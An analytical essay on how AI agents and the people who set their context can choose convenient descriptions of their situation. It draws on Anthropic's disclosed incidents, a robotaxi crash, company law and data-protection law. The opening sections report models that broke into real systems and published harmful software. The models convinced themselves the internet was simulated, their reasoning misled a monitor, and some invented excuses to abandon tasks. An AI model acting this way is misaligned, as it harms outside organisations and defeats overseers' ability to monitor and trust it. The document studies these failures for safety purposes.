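On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact the models could reach the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments. The prompt also put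 no limits on where the model could look. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, because the tests are meant to measure what a model can do.

In a longer assessment, which it corrected on 10 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident from January.

| Model | How the task went wrong | Signs that the target was real | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
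| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | It briefly considered that the machines it found might be unrelated to the exercise | Tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command didn't work; then broke into an outside system |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't find the text in the intended target | It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Wrote that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and carried on |
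| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required publishing harmful software | It met real websites, sign-up checks and security certificates | Decided that the internet was simulated and published the software, which ran on 15 outside systems |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It found real certificates and, much later, the name of a real company | Decided that it was in a sealed replica of the internet, broke into an outside system, and stopped when it recognised the company |

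Mythos 5 came closest to the right answer early on. It wrote that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this was "NOT okay". It then argued that the environment must be staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

### Keeping a false description because it is convenient

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had apparently believed that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in the later assessment. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

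Opus 4.7 resembles the context shopper described at the start of this report. When it discovered that its target was a real company, it should have ended the attack. Instead, it adopted a new description ("a real company that is part of the exercise") that still allowed the attack. Mythos 5 kept the description it had been given, which was the permissive one. The idea of context shopping doesn't obviously cover this case. But if an agent keeps a false context because the true one would stop it, fixing the context in advance has not removed the agent's bias and may have given it an excuse.

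Anthropic came fairly close to testing whether Mythos 5 would have used the same label if it had gained nothing by it. The company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in its written reasoning after only 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies didn't have the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access, and a reasonable reader would give that assurance some weight.

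Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation because the prompt says so. It then sees five independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds go from 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation to 99 to 243, so the model should now assign about a 71% probability to being on the real internet. In practice the signs count for less, because a very faithful simulation would produce all five together. But Mythos 5 took well over a thousand actions on the open internet, and its position hardly changed.

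Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it committed to its plan, after editing the preceding material to make the internet look more real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. When the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never published the software by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

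Opus 4.7 responded to information about what it was permitted to do, but barely to further evidence that the company was real. In the unedited reruns, it took some action against the real company 69% of the time. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%), which makes sense because the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

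In July, Anthropic cautiously cited the internal research model's behaviour as a sign that newer models respond better. Similar tests have since made the model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model had recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### Instructions cannot be false

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's changes. It paused its external cybersecurity tests until new measures were in place. Tests now run without internet access by default, and someone must verify this before each test begins. Testers must also confirm that a task can be solved, since an agent whose target is missing tends to look for another. A live monitor checks the model's actions. If the model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor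 blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

Every prompt must now also state what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions instead of claims. For example, "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not the internet is open, but if the claim turns out to be false, the model has to guess what else in its description is wrong. The sales agent's company could likewise write "Do not delete any account that has received an order this month", which would protect real customers even if somebody has mislabelled the database.

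Instructions can lose their effect as a run continues, however. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 run that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity came in between. Agents ignoring a correct scope is an enforcement problem, but this result also means that whoever sets the scope can't rely on one well-phrased sentence at the start of a 30-hour task.

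Newer models also do better, but not well enough to make the setter's errors harmless. In simulated versions of the hacking task, where the only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake. Since it was fake, it is hard to tell what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a fake one.

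Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has signed an agreement with the evaluation organisation METR for an independent investigation. Outsiders have raised concerns. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar notes that the earliest incident then disclosed went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI had reported a similar failure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' response still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

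### A fallback that relied on the same mistake

Engineers normally specify an automated vehicle's *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions it is built for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. If the vehicle leaves those conditions or something breaks, it performs a preset manoeuvre that ends in a stable stop, called a *minimal risk condition*. An agent could similarly work within the setter's description as long as the description is accurate, and otherwise do something safe that the setter chose beforehand.

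A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 exposed a weakness in this idea. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports, one on the technical causes by Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, and one by a law firm on Cruise's dealings with regulators.

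The taxi braked but hit the woman, and its front wheel ran over her. Its software classified this as a side impact. The taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over, as its designers had intended after a side impact. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

The fallback was reasonable for the situation the software had recorded, since a car that has been hit from the side should usually get out of traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator, explains that the collision software chose between pulling over and staying put. So the choice depended on the software's description of the crash, which was wrong. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three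 errors Exponent found, about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

A design domain does not protect against errors like these. The street and speed were ordinary for the taxi, and Exponent identified no failed hardware or software, so the vehicle received no signal that it was outside the conditions it was built for. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

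The taxi finally stopped because of a separate rule that didn't depend on understanding the crash. One of its wheels was spinning because the woman's body was resisting the movement, and the rule slowed the vehicle to a halt when it wasn't moving as it should. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The rule acted too late, but it worked even though the software still hadn't registered that anyone was there. A fallback for an AI agent should likewise depend as little as possible on the description that may be false. For example, "Stop if the number of records changes while you are not editing" would protect the live database even if the agent had misidentified it.

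Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that the update would have kept the taxi stationary. The update corrects the response to this type of collision, while Koopman's later *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends more generally that a car that has hit a pedestrian wait for a person to confirm remotely that it may move. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over by then.

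### Letting the agent tighten its limits but not loosen them

Under a tighten-only rule, an agent that suspects a description other than the setter's may be true must follow whichever of the two sets the stricter limit. The dilemma at the start of this section included only two options, keeping the setter's description or replacing it, and this rule adds one between them.

If the company has wrongly called the database a copy and the agent suspects that it is live, the agent must work under min(0.9, 0.3) = 0.3, and so stops deleting accounts. If the company has correctly called it live and the agent suspects that it is a copy, the limit is still min(0.3, 0.9) = 0.3. The agent's doubts can therefore lower its limit but never raise it. The agent doesn't have to establish which description is right, and the company can restore the looser limit once somebody has checked.

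The rule would have permitted what the internal research model did when it finally stopped, and forbidden what Opus 4.7 did when it decided that a real company had joined the exercise. It would have helped much less with Mythos 5, because the rule tightens the limits only if the agent admits doubt. In one rerun, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. The company can avoid arguing over such estimates by naming the observations that trigger the stricter limit. One could be a new order arriving in a supposed copy, which separate software could watch for.

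### When the stricter choice does harm

The rule is safe only if doing less is safe. Cruise made its cars pull over because its stranded taxis had previously blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. A car that always stayed where it was after a collision would sometimes be left on a railway crossing. It is easy to tell which of two sets of permissions is stricter, but the taxi had to either stay where it was or pull over, and neither action was simply a more limited version of the other.

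Limits can also conflict, so that tightening one loosens another. Suppose the company sells heaters, and the agent finds complaints in the database about one model catching fire. A privacy rule limits how much detail about customers it may pass on, and a safety rule requires it to pass on enough for the safety team to find the dangerous heaters. If *d* is the amount of detail on a scale from 0 to 1, the two rules might say:

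0.4 ≤ *d* ≤ 0.5

The agent can satisfy both rules at first. It then discovers that the complaints, which the company had described as anonymous, contain names and addresses. It tightens the privacy limit from 0.5 to 0.3, and no value of *d* satisfies both rules any longer. If it obeys the privacy rule, the warning is too vague to use. If it had instead tightened the safety rule by demanding more detail, the customers would have lost their privacy. An instruction to choose the stricter limit can't resolve this conflict until somebody decides which limit takes priority.

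An agent could also use tightening to get out of work or to block a decision. If any doubt is enough to stop a task, an agent disposed to avoid the task only needs to find one. An outsider who can write to the database could also stop the agent by planting signs that the context is false. There is some evidence of the first problem. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for cases in which the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it, and found them in roughly 2 to 3% of episodes. In 18.6% of those cases the model invented an excuse to give up, for instance by calling a task infeasible, reconsidering, and then declaring it impossible anyway. That is well under 1% of all episodes, and giving up on an exercise is not the same as trying to obstruct someone. But it shows that a model can rationalise stopping as well as continuing.

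Worrying too much about this can also do harm, though. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The other did not practise on these tasks, and it lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic suspected that the practice tasks made the first version lazy, and its employees found the second much more usable. It released the second. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 behave worse, and no longer thinks the tasks were particularly to blame for the laziness. I think a company should therefore accept a fair number of needless stops before it trains an agent to stop less.

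### A safe state for each task

The setter can address some of these objections by choosing a safe state for each task beforehand, instead of using the same definition of "stop" for every task. For the customer database, this might mean finishing the current record, deleting nothing more, and keeping a log that lets someone reverse the changes. For the fire complaints, it might mean sending the model number and the number of fires to the safety team at once and withholding the names until a person decides. For a hacking test, it would mean ending the run.

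The agent also has to be able to reach the safe state. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task before it attacked anyone, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up the test software incorrectly. A working exit might have prevented the attack. In reruns with the internal research model, Anthropic added a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised not to penalize justified use. The model used it every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When the reruns started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns in only 40% of cases. An exit seems to work best before the agent has put effort into working around the problem.

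### Reporting a doubt without acting on a new description

An agent that thinks its context is false can tell the setter what it has found, or it can decide for itself what the situation is and act on that. The company could require the sales agent to report that orders are arriving in a database that is supposed to be a copy, since a report changes no permissions. The agent may act on its own description of the situation only when that description adds restrictions and leads to the agreed safe state. If the description would permit something new, the agent has to wait for the setter, however good its evidence is.

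The report should contain the observations as well as the agent's conclusion, because the conclusion may be biased. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards for reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's run, by contrast, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written that it was doing harm, and the actions alone looked harmless. A company should therefore have the evidence checked both with and without the agent's explanation.

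Questions from someone else may bring out doubts that an agent doesn't volunteer. Opus 4.7 initially said in 75% of samples that it was authorised to attack the real company. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it didn't. The model may partly have been agreeing with a pointed question, since Anthropic found that the wording of its questions affected the answers. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit possible harm in a note that it was told the operators would not read (27% against 13%), so an agent may play the problem down when it reports to whoever set the context.

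Somebody must then answer. In the Cruise case, waiting a few seconds would have let the remote staff see that a person was under the car. But an analyst who gets a message that the practice database looks live may reply "It's a copy, carry on" because she was also told it was a copy. She has the authority to restore the limit of 0.9, but her reply adds no information about the database. The company should require whoever answers to check where the agent is connected before lifting the stricter limit, and to record what they found.

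## When the setter picks the context that suits it

The analyst who said the live database was a copy had passed on somebody else's mistake. A setter can also deliberately choose a context that suits it. Suppose the company lets managers declare incidents, and the manager who is curious about Dana's file declares one on Monday morning, before the agent starts work.

The agent does nothing wrong when it opens the file, but Dana is no better off than if the agent had picked the context that suited it, because the limit is 0.8 either way. Fixing the context early moves the choice from the agent to the setter, but the setter still has a motive to pick the higher limit.

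Fixing the context in advance can also make the abuse look more respectable, because the access log will contain an authorised purpose recorded before the task began. The company still benefits, since it can question a manager, read his emails and dismiss him.

### One rule for cases nobody has seen yet

A defender of the remedy can reply that the manager knew too much, because on Monday he already knew whose file he wanted. If he had to write one rule in January for every team's agents for the whole year, he couldn't fit it to Dana's file, and a loose rule would expose his own team's files too. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it, so nobody could tailor the principles to their own advantage.

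An invented example shows what this reply depends on. Suppose the acts that agents propose range evenly in intrusiveness from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1. Each permitted act earns 1 for whoever wanted it and costs the people whose files it touches 2*x*. With a threshold of *t*, the average gain per proposed act is *t*, and the average harm is the integral of 2*x* from 0 to *t*, which is *t*². Everyone together therefore gets:

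*t* − *t*²

This is largest at *t* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. An act with an intrusiveness of 0.5 does exactly as much harm to others as it produces in benefit, and any more intrusive act does more harm than good.

Suppose the manager's team is equally likely to read files or to have its own files read. He expects to gain *t*/2 and lose *t*²/2, so his best threshold is also 0.5, and his selfish choice is the best one for everybody. But if his team's files are the ones being read only one time in three, his expected net gain is 2*t*/3 − *t*²/3, which rises until *t* = 1, so he permits everything.

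The setter hasn't seen any of the cases in either version. Not knowing the cases restrains him only if he also doesn't know which side of them he will be on. A manager writing rules for colleagues may not know that, but a company whose agents read its customers' data usually does.

### Words that put the choice off

The reply fails if the purpose is vague, even when the sides are equal. Suppose the manager writes in January that agents may open files "where the business needs it", and he also interprets the rule. He can then decide that the business needs it whenever his team wants a file, and that it doesn't whenever another team wants one of his. He expects to gain 1/2 per proposed act this way, compared with 1/8 under a threshold of 0.5. The teams together gain nothing, because his team's acts harm the others as much as they benefit his own. He set the rule early, as required, but its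 wording let him decide each case after he had seen it.

A broad purpose does harm in a different way, by leaving the manager nothing to interpret. "Any business purpose whatever" covers both teams' requests, so he gets 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and would prefer the threshold of 0.5. But a company that never has to open its own files to outsiders loses nothing by choosing the broad purpose. It could get much the same result by listing forty narrow purposes, because an action has to fit only one of them.

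Asking the setter to confirm his choice doesn't help much. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that operators who want human approval for high-stakes actions add a confirmation step after Sapien's own check. This would catch a manager who named the wrong file by accident, but a manager who named Dana's file out of curiosity would just confirm.

### When the setter pays for some of the harm

The company could bring a setter's interests closer to everyone else's by charging him for the harm, and a court could do the same to the company. Suppose the company sets the threshold, earns 1 from each permitted act, and pays for a share λ of the harm to outsiders. Its net gain is *t* − λ*t*², which is largest at *t* = 1/(2λ), or at *t* = 1 if that exceeds 1.

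| Share of the harm the company pays | Threshold it chooses | Benefit to everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.625 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A company that pays for half the harm it causes behaves the same as one that pays nothing. The most intrusive act does 2 units of harm to outsiders, so the company pays 1, which is no more than it earns from the act. Above one half, liability takes effect quickly, and a company that pays for 80% of the harm gives up only about 6% of the possible benefit. The threshold of one half comes from the invented numbers, but in general a setter that still profits from the worst act after paying its share has no reason to forbid it.

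The company's choice depends on the share of the harm it *expects* to pay for. Dana has a one-in-five chance of finding out, so full compensation gives an expected share of only 20%, and the company permits everything. A court could correct for this by awarding five times the harm whenever somebody finds out. But if the court misjudged the odds and the expected share came to 200%, the company would choose a threshold of 0.25 and forbid half of the acts worth permitting.

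Better detection has the same effect as bigger awards. If the company has to keep access logs that Dana can see, and her chance of finding out rises from 20% to 80%, the company's best threshold falls from 1 to 0.625 with no change in the law on damages.

### Companies that could do anything

For more than a century, English law tried to hold companies to purposes they had stated in advance. Founders had to list a company's *objects* in a public document, the memorandum of association, and anything outside them was *ultra vires*, or beyond the company's powers. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company had registered to make railway carriages and rolling stock and to work as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors contracted with a man called Riche for the construction of a railway in Belgium, and the company later backed out. In *Ashbury v Riche* (1875), the House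 of Lords held the contract void. It read "general contractors" narrowly, to mean only the sort of contracts mechanical engineers take on, and decided that even the shareholders' unanimous approval could not have made the contract valid.

The Lords enforced the purpose strictly, but the penalty fell on the wrong person. Ashbury's directors had gone beyond the company's objects, yet the company escaped the contract and Riche, who had no part in writing the objects, lost his bargain.

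Founders responded by writing more objects. By the time of *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), a rubber and tobacco company had about thirty paragraphs of them, the last of which made each paragraph an independent main object. The company had underwritten shares in an oil company, and the House of Lords reluctantly accepted that this was within its powers. Lord Wrenbury complained that companies now used the memorandum to bury their real business under a mass of words. But the registrar of companies had accepted this memorandum, and the law treated his certificate as conclusive, so it was too late to reject the memorandum as too broad.

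In *Bell Houses Ltd v City Wall Properties Ltd* (1966), Bell Houses claimed a £20,000 commission from City Wall. Bell Houses built housing estates, and its chairman, Mr Bell, ran it almost single-handed with the board's authorisation. When he learned that City Wall needed £1,000,000 in bridging finance, which was hard to get, he introduced it to a lender he knew. City Wall refused to pay the commission. On the Friday before the trial, its lawyers announced a new defence, that finding finance for other people was outside Bell Houses' objects.

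The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal did not. One paragraph of the memorandum let Bell Houses carry on any other business that its directors thought they could advantageously combine with its existing one, and the court held that their honest opinion was enough. The company's stated purpose therefore covered whatever its directors sincerely considered useful at the time, much as "where the business needs it" covers whatever the manager thinks the business needs.

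*Objects clause and section 3A of the Companies Act 1985* explains that companies had got into the habit of drafting wordy, very broad objects clauses to avoid trouble, and that a 1989 reform let them register simply as a "general commercial company". According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), a company's objects are now unrestricted unless its articles deliberately restrict them. Directors must still respect any restriction, but it has little effect on outsiders, so someone in Riche's position would normally be paid today. A change to the objects takes effect only once the registrar has recorded it.

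This history supports the objection fairly well, because the setters wrote their own limits, gained from loose ones, and faced an official who seldom refused. The history is weaker evidence that loose purposes do harm. Shareholders and lenders can negotiate other protections, and many people who dealt with companies were better off once contracts stopped failing because of the memorandum. Dana cannot bargain that way with the company that runs the agent.

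The law has controlled purposes more strictly where the intended beneficiaries cannot protect themselves. According to the same notes, companies that are charities must still restrict their objects and meet extra requirements when they change them. Vague wording can also invalidate a charitable gift. In *Chichester Diocesan Fund & Board of Finance (Incorporated) v Simpson* (1944), the House of Lords held that a gift in a will for "charitable or benevolent" objects of the executors' choosing was void, because "benevolent" covers more than charity and has no definite limit. The dead man's relatives stood to inherit if the gift failed, so they had good reason to contest the wording. Nobody stood to gain in the same way from challenging a company's thirty paragraphs, except the occasional debtor like City Wall.

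### Data protection and "future research"

Data protection law addresses setters more directly. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the *controller* is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, so the controller is a setter by definition. Article 5(1)(b) requires the controller to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), a group of European data protection regulators, described this principle as a balance between predictability and some flexibility to use existing data for new purposes.

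According to Inside Privacy's *Article 29 Working Party releases new opinion on purpose limitation*, the regulators wanted a stated purpose to be detailed enough to show which uses it includes and excludes. Hogan Lovells' *Article 29 Working Party gives new guidance* lists phrases that usually fail this test without more detail: "improving user experience", "marketing purposes", "IT security purposes" and "future research". The sales agent's company has a similar problem, because its looser context, "incident response", is hardly more exact than "IT security purposes". To pass, the company might have to say that after an unauthorised change to sales data, the agent may read the edit history of the affected files. That purpose excludes Dana's notes on her sick leave.

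The opinion predates the GDPR, but the regulation kept the rule. It also includes a test for new purposes, in Article 6(4). If the person hasn't consented to the new use and no suitable law provides for it, the controller must consider five factors. They apply to Dana's file roughly as follows.

| What the controller must consider | Reading Dana's private notes | Copying out her three sales figures |
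|---|---|---|
| Link between the old purpose and the new one | Notes about sick leave have nothing to do with a sales report | The company recorded the figures to track sales |
| Setting in which it collected the data | An employee would not expect a colleague's software to read them | An employee would expect it |
| Nature of the data | Health information, which has extra protection | Ordinary business data |
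| Possible consequences for her | Colleagues may learn about her illness | Small, unless the report affects her pay |
| Safeguards | None once the agent has read the notes | A colleague with access can copy the figures alone |

The test separates two uses of the same file that had shared a single score of 0.6. Its weakness is that the controller applies it. A company that wanted the notes could call the link "close" and the consequences "minor", although it must be able to defend that judgment to a regulator afterwards.

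Controllers can sometimes avoid the compatibility test by labelling a further use of data as research. Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research* explains that EU law presumes further use for research to be compatible with the original purpose, so the controller does not have to apply the Article 6(4) test. On 16 April 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on scientific research and invited comments until 25 June (Hogan Lovells, 2026). The guidelines list factors that point towards genuine research, but they provide no body to confirm the label before the work begins.

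So if the company calls its project "a study of how illness affects sales", it has the same incentive as an agent that calls missing figures an incident. The draft guidelines limit what it gains from that label. Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board releases new guidelines* notes that a controller whose work lacks the usual signs of research must justify calling it research, and that internal analytics carried out solely for marketing don't qualify. DLA Piper's *EDPB guidelines on scientific research* (2026) adds that the controller still needs a lawful basis for using the data. A controller that collects data as research also needs the full compatibility assessment before moving it into marketing.

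This seems better than trying to make a permissive label's definition airtight. A setter looking for a favorable label gains less from one that removes one requirement out of several than from one that raises the whole limit from 0.3 to 0.8.

Regulators do sometimes punish vaguely stated purposes. In January 2019, the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million, partly because Google had described its purposes too vaguely for users to understand what it did with their data. But the fine doesn't show that controllers in general now state their purposes narrowly, and reading a few privacy policies may raise doubts that they do.

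### A purpose that the seller writes

Many duties in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for, so whoever states that purpose has a large influence on which duties apply. That party is the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 3(12) defines the *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

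Company founders wanted broad purposes because these permitted more, but a provider often wants a modest one, since a risky purpose brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating workers' performance. Suppose a provider's agent can both compile sales figures and rank the people who made the sales. The provider could describe it as "a tool for compiling quarterly sales reports", which is specific enough to satisfy a data protection regulator but omits the ranking. The Act's definition of intended purpose covers sales material, so if the provider's brochure promises managers that the agent will find their weakest salespeople, the provider has stated that purpose as well.

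The provider also makes the first judgment about risk. Article 6, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lets a provider treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. The supplier might argue that its agent only prepares figures for a manager to consider. That argument fails if the system profiles people. Evaluating Dana's work automatically from her personal data counts as profiling, but somebody would have to notice that the agent does this.

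A provider that relies on the exception must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and show it to the authorities on request. The 2024 text also required the provider to register the system in an EU database, but *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, from Digital Policy Alert, records that the 2026 amendment changed the registration requirements. The 2024 text makes a provider liable to a fine if an authority finds that it misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The authority therefore has to prove a motive, which was also the difficulty in telling a shopping agent from an honest one. But a provider's employees email each other about why they chose a description, and an authority can ask to see those emails.

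Article 25 covers a customer who later changes the purpose. Suppose Dana's employer buys the agent for sales reports and then has it rank staff for promotion. Because the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the employer legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. This closes the loophole of buying a tool under a harmless description and using it for something else. It also puts the duties on the party that chose the risky purpose, which company law failed to do in Riche's case.

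Under the article, the original supplier normally has to give the new provider information and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier that knows its customers use the agent in high-risk ways could therefore avoid this duty by prohibiting such use in the instructions, and keep selling the agent.

Nobody yet knows how well any of this works in practice. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* adds that the European Commission has issued only draft guidelines on high-risk classification. There will be no fines for misclassification under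 Article 6 until the duties apply.

### What a stated purpose needs around it

The three bodies of law suggest that a specific purpose is useful only if someone other than the setter checks it against something else. Founders could write nearly any list of objects they liked because the company registrar would accept it. Under the AI Act, the provider's instructions are compared with the provider's advertising, and under Article 25, the purpose on the label is compared with the purpose in use.

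A company can test a purpose before adopting it. It could give the wording and twenty sample files to the analyst, the head of security and somebody from Dana's team, and ask each separately which files the agent may open. If their lists differ widely, the wording leaves the choice to whoever interprets it later. If the lists match but include all twenty files, the purpose is too broad. This test wouldn't find every gap, since nobody can include a case they haven't foreseen, but it would have shown the problem with "where the business needs it" in an afternoon.

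A dated record makes it harder to invent a purpose after the event. If the agent's software stores each context with the time and the setter's name, and the manager can't edit the store, he can't read Dana's file on Tuesday and then, on Wednesday, backdate an incident declaration to Monday. The best evidence that such records change behaviour comes from medicine, where researchers who measure many outcomes can report whichever one makes the treatment look good. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other research practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

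Someone also has to check the records. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared the outcomes reported in 67 trials in leading medical journals with those the researchers had registered or planned, and found 58 trials with discrepancies serious enough to justify a letter to the journal. The journals published 23 of the letters. All the information needed to find the discrepancies was already on record, but the journals' own reviewers had let them through.

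The manager who declares his incident before the agent starts has a perfect record, but the date on it doesn't show why he chose that context. The company could make him state what he has observed as well as what he has decided. Monday's entry would then read "incident: three figures missing, no sign of intrusion". He could still lie, but he would have to put a false statement of fact under his own name, which is riskier than stretching a vague word like "incident".

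Changing the context later needs a stricter check than choosing it at the start, because by then the setter knows the case. A company could require written answers to the five questions of Article 6(4) whenever somebody wants to move a running task to a looser context. The questions would be particularly useful for data the agent has already collected. If an incident lets the agent read edit histories on Tuesday, the company should ask them again before anybody uses those histories on Friday to judge who works hardest. There is little evidence on how honestly controllers answer such questions about themselves, so it would be safer for somebody else to answer them.

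Affected people are well placed to notice when a purpose has been chosen because it suits the setter, if they hear about it. The GDPR generally requires a controller to tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose, and the AI Act requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. Notice does not by itself give people a say, but it makes a complaint more likely, and the liability example shows how much depends on that likelihood.

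German law goes further by giving works councils, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Dana's colleagues would then help to set the rule before anyone knew whose file the agent would seek, and some would expect it to be theirs. This comes closer to the equal odds under which the manager chose 0.5. But co-determination protects groups better than individuals. A council might accept broad access to files in return for something that most employees value more, and Dana could be the only one with private notes in hers.

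### Shopping for an approver

A setter who needs approval to loosen the context can keep asking people until someone approves. Suppose the manager may ask any of five senior colleagues to confirm an incident. All five are honest, and each has an independent 30% chance of saying yes to a doubtful case. If he can ask only one, he has a 30% chance of getting the incident confirmed. If he can keep asking until someone agrees, his chance rises to about 66% with three colleagues (1 − 0.7³) and about 83% with all five (1 − 0.7⁵). Real colleagues' answers would tend to be less independent, so the rise would be smaller. But a manager who knows them can also ask the most lenient one first, as the child in the career example steered its own answer by choosing which parent to ask.

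The company can remove most of this advantage by assigning approvers by rota or at random, and by making a refusal final unless new evidence turns up. It should also record refusals where the next approver will see them. If the log kept only approvals, an incident that four people rejected before a fifth confirmed it would look as if it had been confirmed promptly.

A setter doesn't need to shop around for a lenient approver if the approver already depends on it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a field experiment, published in 2013, on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at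 random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

This is probably the evidence on these checks that bears most directly on approvals for AI agents, because it shows that changing who picks and pays the approver can change what the setter does. An important limitation is that the auditors in Gujarat measured something physical, which somebody else could measure again, whereas deciding whether missing figures amount to an incident is partly a matter of judgment. A second approver who disagreed with the first would therefore not prove that the first was wrong. The company could still re-examine a sample of approvals and look for an approver who says yes much more often than the others.

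Larger setters can choose among approvers too. An AI developer that hires an outside firm to check its limits can pick the firm and decide whether to hire it again. A multinational company can influence which regulator it deals with, because under the GDPR the authority in the country of its main EU establishment generally takes the lead on cross-border cases. Many large technology companies have put that establishment in Ireland, which gives the Irish authority an unusually large share of the important cases. The companies have other reasons for being there, including tax, so their location doesn't prove that they chose Ireland for its regulator.

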